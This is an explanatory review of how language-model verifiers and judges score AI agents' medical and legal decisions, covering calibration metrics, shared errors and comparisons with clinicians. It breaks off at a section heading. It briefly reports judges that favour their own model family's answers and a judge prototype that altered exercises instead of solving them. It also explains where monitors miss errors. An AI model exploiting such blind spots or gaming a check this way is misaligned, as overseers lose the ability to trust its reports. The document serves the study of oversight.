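# Why verifiers of AI agents fall short in specialist fields, and how expert protocols could help

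## What a verifier does and how its scores are judged

A verifier is a program, usually a language model, that judges whether an AI agent's decision is right before anyone acts on it. The agent is also a language model. It works in steps, requesting information or taking an action and then reading the result, until it reaches a decision. Some tasks, such as coding, are easy to check because a computer can run tests in seconds. A medical diagnosis can't be checked this way. The patient's later course may show whether the diagnosis was right, but by then treatment has started, so the verifier has to work from the same incomplete record the agent had.

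*Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a patient who has acute diverticulitis, inflammation of small pouches in the wall of the large bowel. The agent reads the patient's history, which fits the disease. It asks for a physical examination, but the findings on fever and abdominal tenderness do not match what clinical guidelines describe. It asks for laboratory tests, which again suggest diverticulitis, and then for a CT scan, which supports it further. It then diagnoses diverticulitis.

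A trajectory is the full record of such a run (what the agent observed, reasoned and did at each step, and its final answer). A verifier takes the trajectory, or sometimes only the answer, and returns a score. In this example, the verifier recomputed the score after every step. It dropped to 0.5 after the examination and rose again with the laboratory results and the scan.

An agent that stopped after the patient's history and answered "diverticulitis" would also have been right. Whether a verifier should give that run a lower score depends on what the score is meant to measure and how people want to use it.

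### What the score is for

A hospital could block every diagnosis that scores below a threshold, or send the doubtful ones to a clinician and let the rest through. It could also run the agent several times on the same patient and keep the highest-scoring attempt, a procedure known as best-of-N. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), argues for scores during the run as well, so that an agent can re-plan, ask or stop, because a score that arrives only with the final answer comes too late to show where things went wrong.

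Of these jobs, best-of-N only requires the scores to rank attempts at the same case, so it works perfectly even if the right attempt scores 0.31 and the wrong ones 0.30. Deciding which cases to send to a clinician requires a score of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of being right, because the decision depends on that probability. Suppose that acting on a wrong diagnosis costs five times as much as a clinician's review. If the diagnosis is right with probability p, acting on it without review has an expected cost of 5(1 − p), and a review costs 1. Acting without review therefore has the lower expected cost only when p is above 0.8. If the error costs twenty times as much as the review, the threshold rises to 0.95.

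### The main kinds of verifier

Most of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compare fall into a few families:

- A true-or-false probe asks a model whether the agent's answer is correct and uses the probability that the model assigns to "true" as the score.
- An LLM judge works from a prompt alone: a language model assesses the output and writes down a score, without any training for the task.
- Self-consistency runs the agent many times and treats the share of runs that agree as the confidence.
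- Semantic entropy also samples many runs, but measures how widely their answers scatter across different meanings.
- Self-verification starts from the answer and checks whether it supports what the agent observed.
- Retrieval-based verifiers look up an outside document and hand it to the judge along with the agent's work.
- Reward models learn from labelled examples, an outcome reward model to score a whole answer or trajectory and a process reward model to score each step.
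- Protocol-based verifiers compare the agent's steps with a written expert standard, as GLEAN, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, does with clinical guidelines.

### Discrimination and calibration

The quality of a verifier's scores depends on their discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right decisions from wrong ones. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a verifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the decisions it scores at 80% turn out right.

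Four measures recur throughout the literature. For each decision i out of n, the verifier gives a score pᵢ, and zᵢ is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. Pair every right decision with every wrong one, and count how often the right one has the higher score, with half a point for a tie:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right decision scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs)

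An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it, and it therefore can't measure overconfidence.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. Sort the decisions into groups of similar score, typically ten bands of equal width. For each group k, holding nₖ decisions, compare the average score (confₖ) with the share that was right (accₖ), and average the gaps:

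ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |accₖ − confₖ|

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − zᵢ)²

Risk@0.5 is the error rate among the half of the decisions in which the verifier is most confident:

Risk@0.5 = (wrong decisions in the top-scoring half) / (n/2)

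These can differ greatly. For example, suppose an agent has made ten decisions, five right and five wrong. Verifier A gives each right decision 0.95 and each wrong one 0.85, while Verifier B gives every decision 0.5.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the five right decisions | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Score for the five wrong decisions | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |
| ECE | 0.45 | 0 |
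| Brier score | 0.3625 | 0.25 |
| Risk@0.5 | 0 | 0.5 on average |
| Wrong decisions let through at a bar of 0.8 | 5 | 0 |

Verifier A scores every right decision above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1, but its probabilities are badly off. The decisions it scored at 0.95 were all right, a gap of 0.05, and those it scored at 0.85 were all wrong, a gap of 0.85. The two groups are the same size, so the ECE is the average of the gaps, 0.45. The ECE depends somewhat on the grouping. If one wide band held all ten decisions, the average score would be 0.9 and the accuracy 0.5, giving an ECE of 0.4. The Brier score is the average of 0.05² and 0.85², or 0.3625. Verifier B is perfectly calibrated, since half of the decisions it scored at 0.5 were right, but its scores are useless for telling right decisions from wrong ones.

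If the hospital sets the threshold at 0.8 and takes the scores at face value, Verifier A lets all ten decisions through, including five wrong ones. The harm from those errors is equivalent to the burden of 25 reviews. Verifier B sends all ten decisions to a clinician, a burden of only 10 reviews. Verifier A therefore does more harm, even though it sorts the decisions perfectly and Verifier B's scores give no information about which ones are right.

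Verifier A is still the better choice. Someone with a few labelled cases could find that its score of 0.85 means "wrong" and relabel the scores, which is roughly what recalibration methods do. Relabelling can't help Verifier B, because its scores carry no information about which decisions are right. Best-of-N can use Verifier A's scores without recalibration.

The two defects are therefore separate, and a verifier can do well on AUROC while failing completely on ECE, or the reverse. A paper that reports only one of these measures leaves out information a hospital would need.

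The Brier score responds to both properties at once, which makes it a decent single number and a poor explanation. When r is the share of decisions that were right, and all scores within a group are equal, the Brier score splits exactly into three terms:

Brier = miscalibration − separation + r(1 − r)

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a group's score and its accuracy, and separation is the average squared distance between a group's accuracy and r. The sum is 0.3625 − 0.25 + 0.25 for Verifier A and 0 − 0 + 0.25 for Verifier B. The last term depends only on the base rate, the share of decisions that were correct before any verification, so a Brier score of 0.2 could be fairly good on one set of cases and worse than a constant guess on another.

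Risk@0.5 also depends on how often the agent is wrong overall. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an LLM judge checked a small agent's diagnoses. It separated correct from incorrect diagnoses about equally well for two diseases, with an AUROC of 0.65 for pancreatitis and 0.64 for cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder). Yet its Risk@0.5 was 0.55 for pancreatitis and 0.26 for cholecystitis, probably because the agent was wrong far more often about pancreatitis. If more than half of an agent's decisions are wrong, even a flawless verifier has to include some wrong ones in the half it scores highest.

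Real verifiers can come close to the pure cases in the table, doing well on one measure and poorly on another. Zhang and colleagues tested Med-PRM, a process reward model trained on medical questions and answers. On one agent's diverticulitis diagnoses, it reached an AUROC of 0.81, a fair degree of separation, but had an ECE of 0.48 and a Brier score of 0.47. The LLM judge showed nearly the reverse pattern on cholecystitis, with an AUROC of only 0.64 but an ECE of 0.09 and a Brier score of 0.23. These figures come from different diseases and different agents, so they can't be used to rank the two methods.

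Agents work in steps, and calibrated scores for each step don't determine the probability that the whole task is done correctly. Suppose a task has two steps, the agent gets each right 80% of the time, and a verifier scores every step at 0.8. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but the chance that both steps are right is 64% if the errors are independent, 80% if they always occur together, and 60% if they never do. The step scores alone are not enough to determine which case applies. Lin and colleagues make the general point with a different counterexample, and in experiments with four models on runs of up to 50 steps, they found that errors at different steps tend to occur together. A verifier for agents therefore has to estimate the probability that the final decision is right given the whole trajectory, which it can't do by multiplying the step scores.

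### The diagnostic task behind much of the evidence

Much of the evidence on verifying medical agents rests on a task from *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024). The task uses the records of 2,400 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified health records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. All had come to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain, and each had one of four main diagnoses: appendicitis (957 patients), cholecystitis (648), pancreatitis (538) or diverticulitis (257).

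The model starts with only the history of the present illness. At each turn it writes down its thoughts, then either requests more information or commits to a diagnosis and treatment plan. It can request a physical examination, specific laboratory tests, or an imaging scan of a specified type and body region. The software looks up the request in the patient's real record and returns only that result. If the hospital never did the test, the software reports it as unavailable and the model has to try something else. To avoid revealing the diagnosis, Hager and colleagues kept only the "findings" part of each radiology report, since the radiologist's conclusion often named the disease, and blanked out any other mention of it.

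A diagnosis counts as correct if the first disease the model names matches the recorded one, allowing for medically correct synonyms, regardless of how the model reached it. One of the models, WizardLM, asked for a physical examination in only 64% of cases, although all the guidelines recommend one, and its correct diagnoses counted in full whether or not it had asked. When later work adopts this standard, a verifier gets credit for predicting the answer, and how careful the procedure was matters only if it helps with that prediction.

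On 80 patients, with all the information supplied up front, four hospital physicians got about nine in ten diagnoses right, and the models' average accuracy was 16 to 25 percentage points lower. On the full set of patients, the accuracy of the three models that could do the stepwise task fell from 59–68% to 46–55% when they had to gather the information themselves. Some of their errors were elementary. When given a laboratory value with the normal range printed beside it, the three models recognised a high result as high between 24% and 77% of the time.

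These results are dated, because all the models tested descended from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Hager and colleagues could not use GPT-4 or any other model they couldn't download, because the MIMIC data agreement forbade sending records to outside servers. The restriction still applies, and Zhang and colleagues cite it as their reason for using two downloadable Qwen models, the larger with 30 billion parameters, as both the agents and the judges in their tests. Much of what follows about verifiers therefore concerns models well below the frontier.

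For the most advanced systems, the comparison with physicians has reversed. In October 2026 a study in *Science* described MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, and Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts, which decides what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to revise its working hypotheses. Its hardest test used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An earlier preprint on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), had recast these cases as stepwise encounters, in which the diagnostician must choose the questions and tests and decide when to commit to a diagnosis.

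MAI-DxO got 83% of these cases right. Physicians with textbooks and online references got 36%, and physicians without them got 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese technology report, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, the coordination added to it, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best.

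The results of the two studies can't be compared directly to measure change over time. The physicians in the older study were correct about 90% of the time because their cases were common diseases with standard tests, whereas the journal's cases were chosen because they had baffled people. The Microsoft study also used simulated encounters and compared its system with generalists working alone, although real patients of this kind would go to specialists. Still, the case for verifiers can no longer rest on the claim that medical agents are worse than doctors.

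The case for verification has to rest on the errors that remain. At 83% accuracy, MAI-DxO was wrong on about 50 of the 304 cases, and on the emergency set it was wrong one time in five. Those errors may also be harder to catch. A generalist who would solve a third of such cases unaided is poorly placed to review a system that solves five-sixths of them, although recognising a bad diagnosis is probably easier than finding a good one. The base rate also affects how an automatic verifier's scores should be judged. Scoring every one of these diagnoses at 0.83 would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.14, far better than Verifier B's 0.25, but would not separate the wrong diagnoses from the right ones.

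### Two suspected causes

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of existing verifiers to "a lack of domain knowledge and limited calibration". This is a hypothesis, and its two parts lead to different predictions. If verifiers lack domain knowledge, giving them the relevant expert text should improve their discrimination and raise the AUROC. If they are poorly calibrated, fitting a correction on labelled cases should lower the ECE but leave the AUROC roughly unchanged.

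Poor scores could also have other causes. No guideline will fix a model's inability to tell a high laboratory value from a normal one, and a better model might need less help from guidelines. An error may also leave no trace in the trajectory, in which case a verifier could miss it even with complete medical knowledge.

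## Verifiers that rely on what the model already knows

If a lack of knowledge makes verifiers fail, the failure should be clearest in methods that use only a language model and the record of the case. Five common ones are P(True), the LLM judge, self-verification, self-consistency and semantic entropy. They cost little to run and need no labelled cases, so researchers who propose something more elaborate usually use them as baselines, as Zhang and colleagues did with GLEAN.

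An invented example helps show which errors each method can catch. A man has appendicitis, with pain low on the right side of his abdomen and a normal white-cell count. The agent's model has learned a rule that a normal count excludes appendicitis, so the agent answers "diverticulitis". The rule is false, since a minority of patients with appendicitis have a normal count, but it resembles the true rule that a high count makes appendicitis more likely.

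### How the five methods produce a score

P(True) is the usual name for the true-or-false probe. The prompt sets out the case, the agent's work and its answer, and the model replies YES or NO. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the verifier reads off the probability of YES. Often it sets all the other tokens except NO aside first:

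P(True) = p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO))

If YES gets 0.72, NO gets 0.18 and other words share the rest, the score is 0.8. Computing the score takes a single pass through the model but requires token probabilities, which not every commercial provider gives. The score depends on the prompt and on what the model learned in training. If the verifying model learned the same false rule about white cells as the agent, the normal count in the record raises the probability of YES, and the agent's mistake may score higher than it would have without the blood test.

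An LLM judge reads the same material, but it can follow a rubric and reason in writing before giving a score. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used LLM judges on medical tasks. Of these, 132 used prompting, and only six retrieved outside documents for the judge. Some studies give the judge a reference answer. Without either, the judge has only the prompt and its training to rely on.

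Written reasoning lets a judge check for contradictions and for conclusions that don't follow from the step before, but it doesn't protect against a well-presented mistake. Li and colleagues describe judges that rewarded fluent text despite factual errors, mistook clear organisation for completeness, and treated an assertive tone as a sign of professional credibility. An agent that clearly but wrongly explains why a normal white-cell count excludes appendicitis could score better with such a judge than one that reaches the right diagnosis with a clumsy explanation. Judges also invent faults, and one prototype built on GPT-4o altered matching exercises rather than solving them as given.

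Self-verification takes the answer as true and asks the model, for one observation at a time, whether it is what one would expect in a patient with that disease. In its simplest form the score is the share that pass:

score = (observations consistent with the answer) / (observations checked)

Checking whether an answer fits the record can catch one that ignores part of it, such as a diagnosis of cholecystitis after a scan has shown a normal gallbladder. But the check doesn't include rival diagnoses, so it can't detect one that explains the observations equally well. For example, a wrong diagnosis of diverticulitis passes because pain low on the right and a normal white-cell count are both compatible with it.

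Self-verification checks P(findings | disease), but a hospital needs P(disease | findings), and the two can differ greatly. Suppose the findings are equally likely under diverticulitis and appendicitis, and the patient must have one or the other. At the rates among Hager and colleagues' patients, the chance of diverticulitis would be 257/(257 + 957), or 21%, but self-verification would still give a diagnosis of diverticulitis a full score.

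Self-consistency scores an answer by how often the model reaches it across repeated runs, so it needs no judge. If 17 of 20 runs end in "diverticulitis", that answer scores 0.85. The runs differ because the model picks its words with some randomness, but they all draw on the same knowledge. The method is therefore good at exposing errors that occur in some runs and not others, such as a misread number or a forgotten test, but it misses a false rule that the model applies in every run, because that rule causes no disagreement between runs.

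For semantic entropy, a language model first sorts the answers from such runs into groups by meaning, placing two answers together if each implies the other, so that "acute diverticulitis" and "an inflamed diverticulum of the colon" count as one. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where the sum runs over all groups. (Some versions weight the answers by the model's probabilities instead of counting them.) With 17 answers for diverticulitis, two for appendicitis and one for cholecystitis, H comes to 0.52 using natural logarithms. It would be 1.10 if the three groups were equally large, and it is zero when every run agrees. Low entropy counts as high confidence.

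Since H describes the whole set of samples, every run on the same patient gets the same value. Semantic entropy can therefore flag an uncertain case for review but, unlike self-consistency, can't pick the best of several attempts. Farquhar and colleagues, who described the method in *Nature* in 2024, designed it to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and did not claim that it would detect systematic ones.

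### Shared and repeated mistakes

Drawing more samples from a model doesn't correct its systematic errors. When a model diagnoses the same patient repeatedly, the share of runs that return "diverticulitis" approaches the probability that the model gives that diagnosis. Ten thousand runs estimate this probability more precisely than twenty, but it can still differ from the probability that the patient has diverticulitis.

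A separate judge faces a related problem. How often it makes the same mistakes as the agent matters as much as how accurate it is. Suppose an agent correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 patients, each of whom has one of four diseases. The judge works out its own diagnosis for each patient, is also right 80% of the time, and approves the agent's answer when it matches its own.

| How the judge's mistakes relate to the agent's | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approved answers that are right |
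|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, and spread evenly over the wrong diseases | 64 | about 1 | 98% |
| The judge repeats half of the agent's mistakes | 70 | 10 | 87.5% |
| The judge repeats all of them | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but its approval is useless in the last row because 80% of the answers were correct to begin with.

In practice, judges don't always solve the case afresh, and checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A model that overlooked a scan result while gathering evidence might well notice it when asked directly whether the scan fits the diagnosis. So a judge built on the agent's own model can still help catch careless errors. The argument concerns errors that come from a false belief shared by the agent and the judge, and how much it matters in practice depends on how common those errors are.

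*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan et al., 2025) separates errors that a model repeats across samples from errors that vary. The varying errors became much rarer in larger models, while the repeated ones stayed about as frequent or increased. All four types of detection method tested struggled with the repeated errors. If that pattern holds for medical agents, self-consistency and semantic entropy are best at catching the errors that better models already make less often. Tan and colleagues also found that different models often repeat different errors, and they improved detection by adding evidence from a second model's internal states.

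*No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) tested how well LLM judges grade responses to questions they can't answer themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and experts marked 1,200 responses from various language models to these and to a set of harder general questions. Without a correct reference answer, the judges agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer correctly themselves. Giving them expert-written answers largely removed the problem. This is the closest to a direct test of whether judges fail because they lack knowledge, but its specialist questions came only from finance, and it used single answers rather than agent trajectories, which give a judge more evidence.

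Using a judge from another company should reduce the overlap, but *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) suggests that it doesn't remove it. Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical dialogues, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe reply would point out that information was missing, ask for it, or qualify the advice. Four models from four companies (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash) replied to every truncated conversation, and the same four models then judged all 200 replies.

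According to a majority of these judges, the four models gave an overconfident reply in 10%, 26%, 32% and 34% of conversations. If their failures had been independent, all four would have failed together in about 0.14 of the 50 conversations, so probably never, and none would have failed in about 15. In fact, all four failed in three conversations and none failed in 26. Some prompts are harder than others, which would produce this clustering even without shared false beliefs, and the deletions damaged a few prompts. But whatever the reason, a judge is little help if it fails on the same hard cases as the agent.

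There is also some evidence that judges favour agents that use the same model or a close relative. For *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) collected answers from five language models to 3,800 medical questions and had nine models mark them. Four of the five models that marked their own answers rated them 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than models from other families did. The exception, Qwen3-4B, rated its own answers 4 points less favourably. In five of six cases, a model also rated the answers of another model in its family more favourably than models from other families did. These comparisons are with other models' ratings, not doctors', so they don't establish that the extra approvals were mistaken.

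Afrasyab found a similar pattern, but its size is less certain. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average. Part of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient with all the models. Adjusting for that reduced the gap to about 10 or 11 points, which is not distinguishable from zero with only 50 conversations. When the results for all four models were pooled, the models favoured their own replies, with a p-value of 0.04. This is the lowest value the test could produce, because there are only 24 ways to match four judges with four models. The choice of judge still had a large effect on how safe GPT-5.5 appeared. It ranked second-safest of the four models when it was the only judge, with 14% of its replies rated overconfident, but the other three judges put the rate at 30%, close to the worst.

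### How far judges agree with clinicians

Most of the direct evidence on LLM judges compares their marks with those of experts. The raw share of matching verdicts can mislead. Two raters who each approve 90% of answers at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater approves. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

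Li and colleagues reviewed work published up to February 2026. Thirteen studies in their review reported raw agreement between judges and experts, from 0.66 to 0.96 with a median of 0.83. Ten reported κ, from 0.59 to 0.88 with a median of 0.78, and thirteen reported correlations between scores, from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. These figures are respectable, and better than one might expect from the argument about shared mistakes.

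These agreement figures come from a minority of the 134 studies, and researchers whose judge did badly may be less inclined to publish the comparison. The tasks matter even more, because judges did best where the task was narrow and the rubric explicit. The highest agreement, 0.96, came from a panel of four models scoring multiple-choice questions based on guidelines. Checking 13,290 individual statements in hospital summaries gave 0.89, while rating mental-health counselling gave 0.73. Even on a narrow task, agreement could drop sharply when the material changed. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a κ of 0.78 when validating medical concepts, but 0.24 on versions the researchers had altered.

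The strongest case for LLM judges comes from the German study by Philipp and colleagues. The questions came from flashcards that medical students use to prepare for their state examination, each with one gap to fill. Ten physicians marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. The comparison with the judges uses a core set of 200 questions that all ten marked. Each physician's agreement with the majority of the other nine averaged κ = 0.709. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten, so it was about as good as one of the physicians at this task.

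However, both the judge and the physicians could see the reference answer from the flashcard. The instructions described it as guidance and told the raters to use their own medical criteria, but a judge that can see the answer is hardly relying on its own knowledge. The answers were also just a word or a short term. Philipp and colleagues didn't run the judges without the reference, so their data can't show how much it contributed.

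In the same study, the typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers. Two small models abstained on 4% and 6% of answers, but hardly more often on hard questions than on easy ones. A hospital that wants doubtful cases sent to a clinician therefore can't rely on the judge to flag cases it can't assess.

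The missing-information study had no reference answers, so it more closely resembles checking an agent's work. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, a physician, assessed whether 50 of the 200 replies responded appropriately to the missing information. They did not know which model had written each reply or what the judges had decided.

| Rater | Replies approved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
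| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Stricter clinician | 52% |

All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. Only GPT-5.5 was also clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The judges unanimously approved 31 of the 50 replies, but the stricter clinician accepted only 74% of these and the more lenient one 84%.

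If the judges were only too lenient, the flaw would be fairly harmless, because a hospital could raise the threshold for approval. Afrasyab's figures can also be used to check how well the judges separate good replies from bad. If each reply is scored by how many of the four judges approved it, the AUROC is 0.78 against the stricter clinician's verdicts and 0.74 against the more lenient clinician's. The panel could therefore tell good replies from bad to some extent, but changing the threshold would not fix much of its error.

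The study has weaknesses. One person designed it, took part in the marking and audited the prompts. The automatic deletions cut 24 of the 33 distinct prompts mid-word, 14 prompts were still answerable afterwards, and seven were rewriting or administrative tasks that did not call for caution. But those faulty items did not cause the gap between judges and humans. On the 28 replies to prompts that had lost clinically important information, the judges' approval rate was 29 percentage points higher than that of the majority of the three human raters, compared with 21 points over the whole set.

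The same four judges answered 92% to 96% of 100 questions from a US medical licensing benchmark correctly, so doing well on such questions is not enough to make a model judge caution the way a strict clinician would. Afrasyab concludes that the problem is "calibration, not knowledge". That conclusion may be premature, because knowing which missing detail makes advice unsafe is a kind of clinical knowledge, and licensing questions supply all the relevant details in advance.

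*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reported poorer agreement between a model judge and physicians on full clinical opinions. Six physicians rated reports that language models had written about 110 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, scoring each of eight qualities from 0 to 3. The judge, OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-120B, differed from the physicians by 0.86 points on average. An automatic search for better judging instructions reduced this error to 0.78 points, measured on at most 30 cases kept out of the search. The judge's scoring improved most on factual accuracy and treatment plans.

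The judge did worst on the quality of the final conclusion, even though this was the only criterion for which it could see the correct diagnosis. Its error was 1.67 points, and tuning failed to reduce it. Always answering 1.5 could never be off by more than 1.5 points, although the reported errors may include a penalty for replies without a usable score. The result suggests that supplying the right answer solves only part of a judge's problem when the material is longer than a flashcard. However, the figure is uncertain because the sample was small, and the criterion also covers clarity, evidence and the handling of uncertainty. Bokov and colleagues also cite a comparison by Williams and colleagues, in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria and pooling the judges helped little.

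### Law

A mistaken legal document can still impress readers if it is fluent. A striking example comes from Poland, where the National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts and selects its members by examination. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the 2025 examination under the same time limits as the human candidates. Each model wrote a judgment on a set case, and the official committee marked it. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the judgments, the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

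| Writer of the judgment | Total from the committee (of 100) | Total from GPT-4o (of 100) | Use of legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

With a pass mark of 50 points, the committee failed every paper, while GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. The committee found citations of provisions that don't exist, real provisions applied to the wrong point, and reasoning that contradicted itself. On language and style, which carried 10 points, GPT-4o's marks were within a point of the committee's except for Bielik. Good style also influenced the committee at first. According to Karp and colleagues, the judgments seemed correct at first glance, and the faults emerged only on closer reading.

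Three papers and one judge, a model from 2024, are too little evidence for a general rate. The committee probably also knew that machines had written the papers, which may have made it less forgiving. But harsher grading is unlikely to explain a difference of 28 points out of 30 on all three papers. Lack of information can't explain it either, since GPT-4o had the correct analysis in its prompt. It apparently didn't compare the text with the analysis closely enough, so supplying the right document may not by itself make a judge reliable.

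In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) used ten cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each case, a legal expert extracted a set of passages that supposedly justified finding a violation, and software extracted two more sets. A second expert then decided whether each of the 30 sets was sufficient to reach that finding. Of three downloadable LLM judges, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters agreed best with this expert, at a κ of 0.40. The 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71, so the true agreement could be almost nil or quite good. Showing the judges examples of the second expert's earlier assessments raised one model's agreement but lowered Llama's to 0.30.

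### When the experts disagree with each other

All these comparisons treat the expert's judgment as correct, but experts disagree with one another. In the German study, pairs of physicians had an average κ of only 0.612 when judging whether a one-word answer was right, even with the reference answer in front of them. Li and colleagues describe a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time. The same verdicts received different scores because the definition of the right answer changed.

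The two clinicians in the missing-information study disagreed on 13 of the 50 replies (κ = 0.47). Any judge must contradict one of them on those 13, so a judge's average agreement with the two clinicians could not exceed 87%. In Afrasyab's counts, Grok 4.3 agreed with the stricter clinician on 78% of replies and with the more lenient one on 76%, while the clinicians agreed with each other on 74%. By that measure, Grok was no more of an outlier than either clinician. GPT-5.5 agreed with the stricter clinician on 64% of replies and with the more lenient one on 78%.

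This weakens the claim that LLM judges as a class fall short of clinicians, but GPT-5.5's errors were still one-sided. When it disagreed with the stricter clinician, it approved 17 replies that the clinician rejected and rejected one that the clinician approved. Two humans who disagree at random will let through some bad decisions and hold back some good ones, whereas a judge that nearly always errs towards approval will mainly let through bad ones. Grok's disagreements with the more lenient clinician were balanced, with five in one direction and seven in the other.

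Disagreement between experts matters less where the patient's record settles the diagnosis, as in the task from Hager and colleagues. It matters a lot for questions such as whether an agent had gathered enough evidence. To answer those, a judge may need guidance on whose standard to apply, as well as more medical knowledge.

### Whether stronger models close the gap

Within a single study, stronger judges usually do better. In the German benchmark, κ rose from 0.327 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 0.558 for the 27-billion-parameter version, and from 0.595 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash. Philipp and colleagues ran the judges on the lowest reasoning settings available, so the best ones would probably have done better with more reasoning. The weak judges saw the same reference answers as the strong ones, so a good part of the improvement came from better reading and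 comparing, not just from knowing more medicine.

On some tasks, a small model can judge as well as larger ones. In *Beyond Correctness*, De Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026) asked judges to pick the better answer in each of about 3,000 biomedical pairs. They had made the worse answer by introducing errors automatically, so they knew the right verdict without asking an expert. Three large commercial models, o4-mini, GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.6, did better on average than an 8-billion-parameter model the researchers had trained as a judge, and clearly better on questions in the style of medical exams. But the small judge matched or beat them at checking clinical trial details extracted from papers, and on questions about research abstracts. In both tasks the prompt includes the text to check against, so how much a model remembers matters less.

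In the same experiment, De Oliveira and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by how close the two were in quality. Their best judge picked the better answer in 90% of the easy pairs and 69% of the hard ones, where the answers were closer. Guessing would give 50%. Better agents make fewer crude errors, which leaves harder cases to judge, so a judge that improves along with them may show little progress.

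In the missing-information study, which offers the clearest evidence on frontier judges from 2026, the stronger models weren't stricter. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 approved more replies than Gemini 3.5 Flash, a cheaper model, and agreed less often with the stricter clinician. Four judges and 50 replies are too few to show that stronger models are worse judges, but the result counts against the hope that leniency will disappear on its own as models improve.

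A judge that is much stronger than the agent should catch many of the agent's mistakes. But unless cost or rules about patient data prevented it, a hospital with access to the stronger model would normally use it as the agent. The judge would then have to check the best available model, and another copy of that model is poorly suited to finding its mistakes. Giving the judge better information can sometimes help more than using a better model. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, given high-quality reference answers, agreed with human experts more closely than the far larger GPT-4o did with references written by a language model.

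## Errors the verifier has no evidence to see

A verifier can't catch an error that its evidence doesn't show, even if it has medical knowledge and well-calibrated scores. Suppose an agent orders a drug without first looking up the blood test that determines whether the patient needs it, then reports that it placed the order. The report is true, and an agent that did look up the test would have written the same one. Even a specialist who saw only the report couldn't tell whether the agent had looked up the test.

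*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a lack of knowledge from a lack of evidence. A judge may not know a fact about the world, such as the current dosing rule for a drug. It may also lack an observation about the case, such as what a database contained when the agent acted. A guideline can supply the dosing rule, but it can't show whether the agent looked at the patient's blood test.

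### Why no verifier can detect an error outside its view

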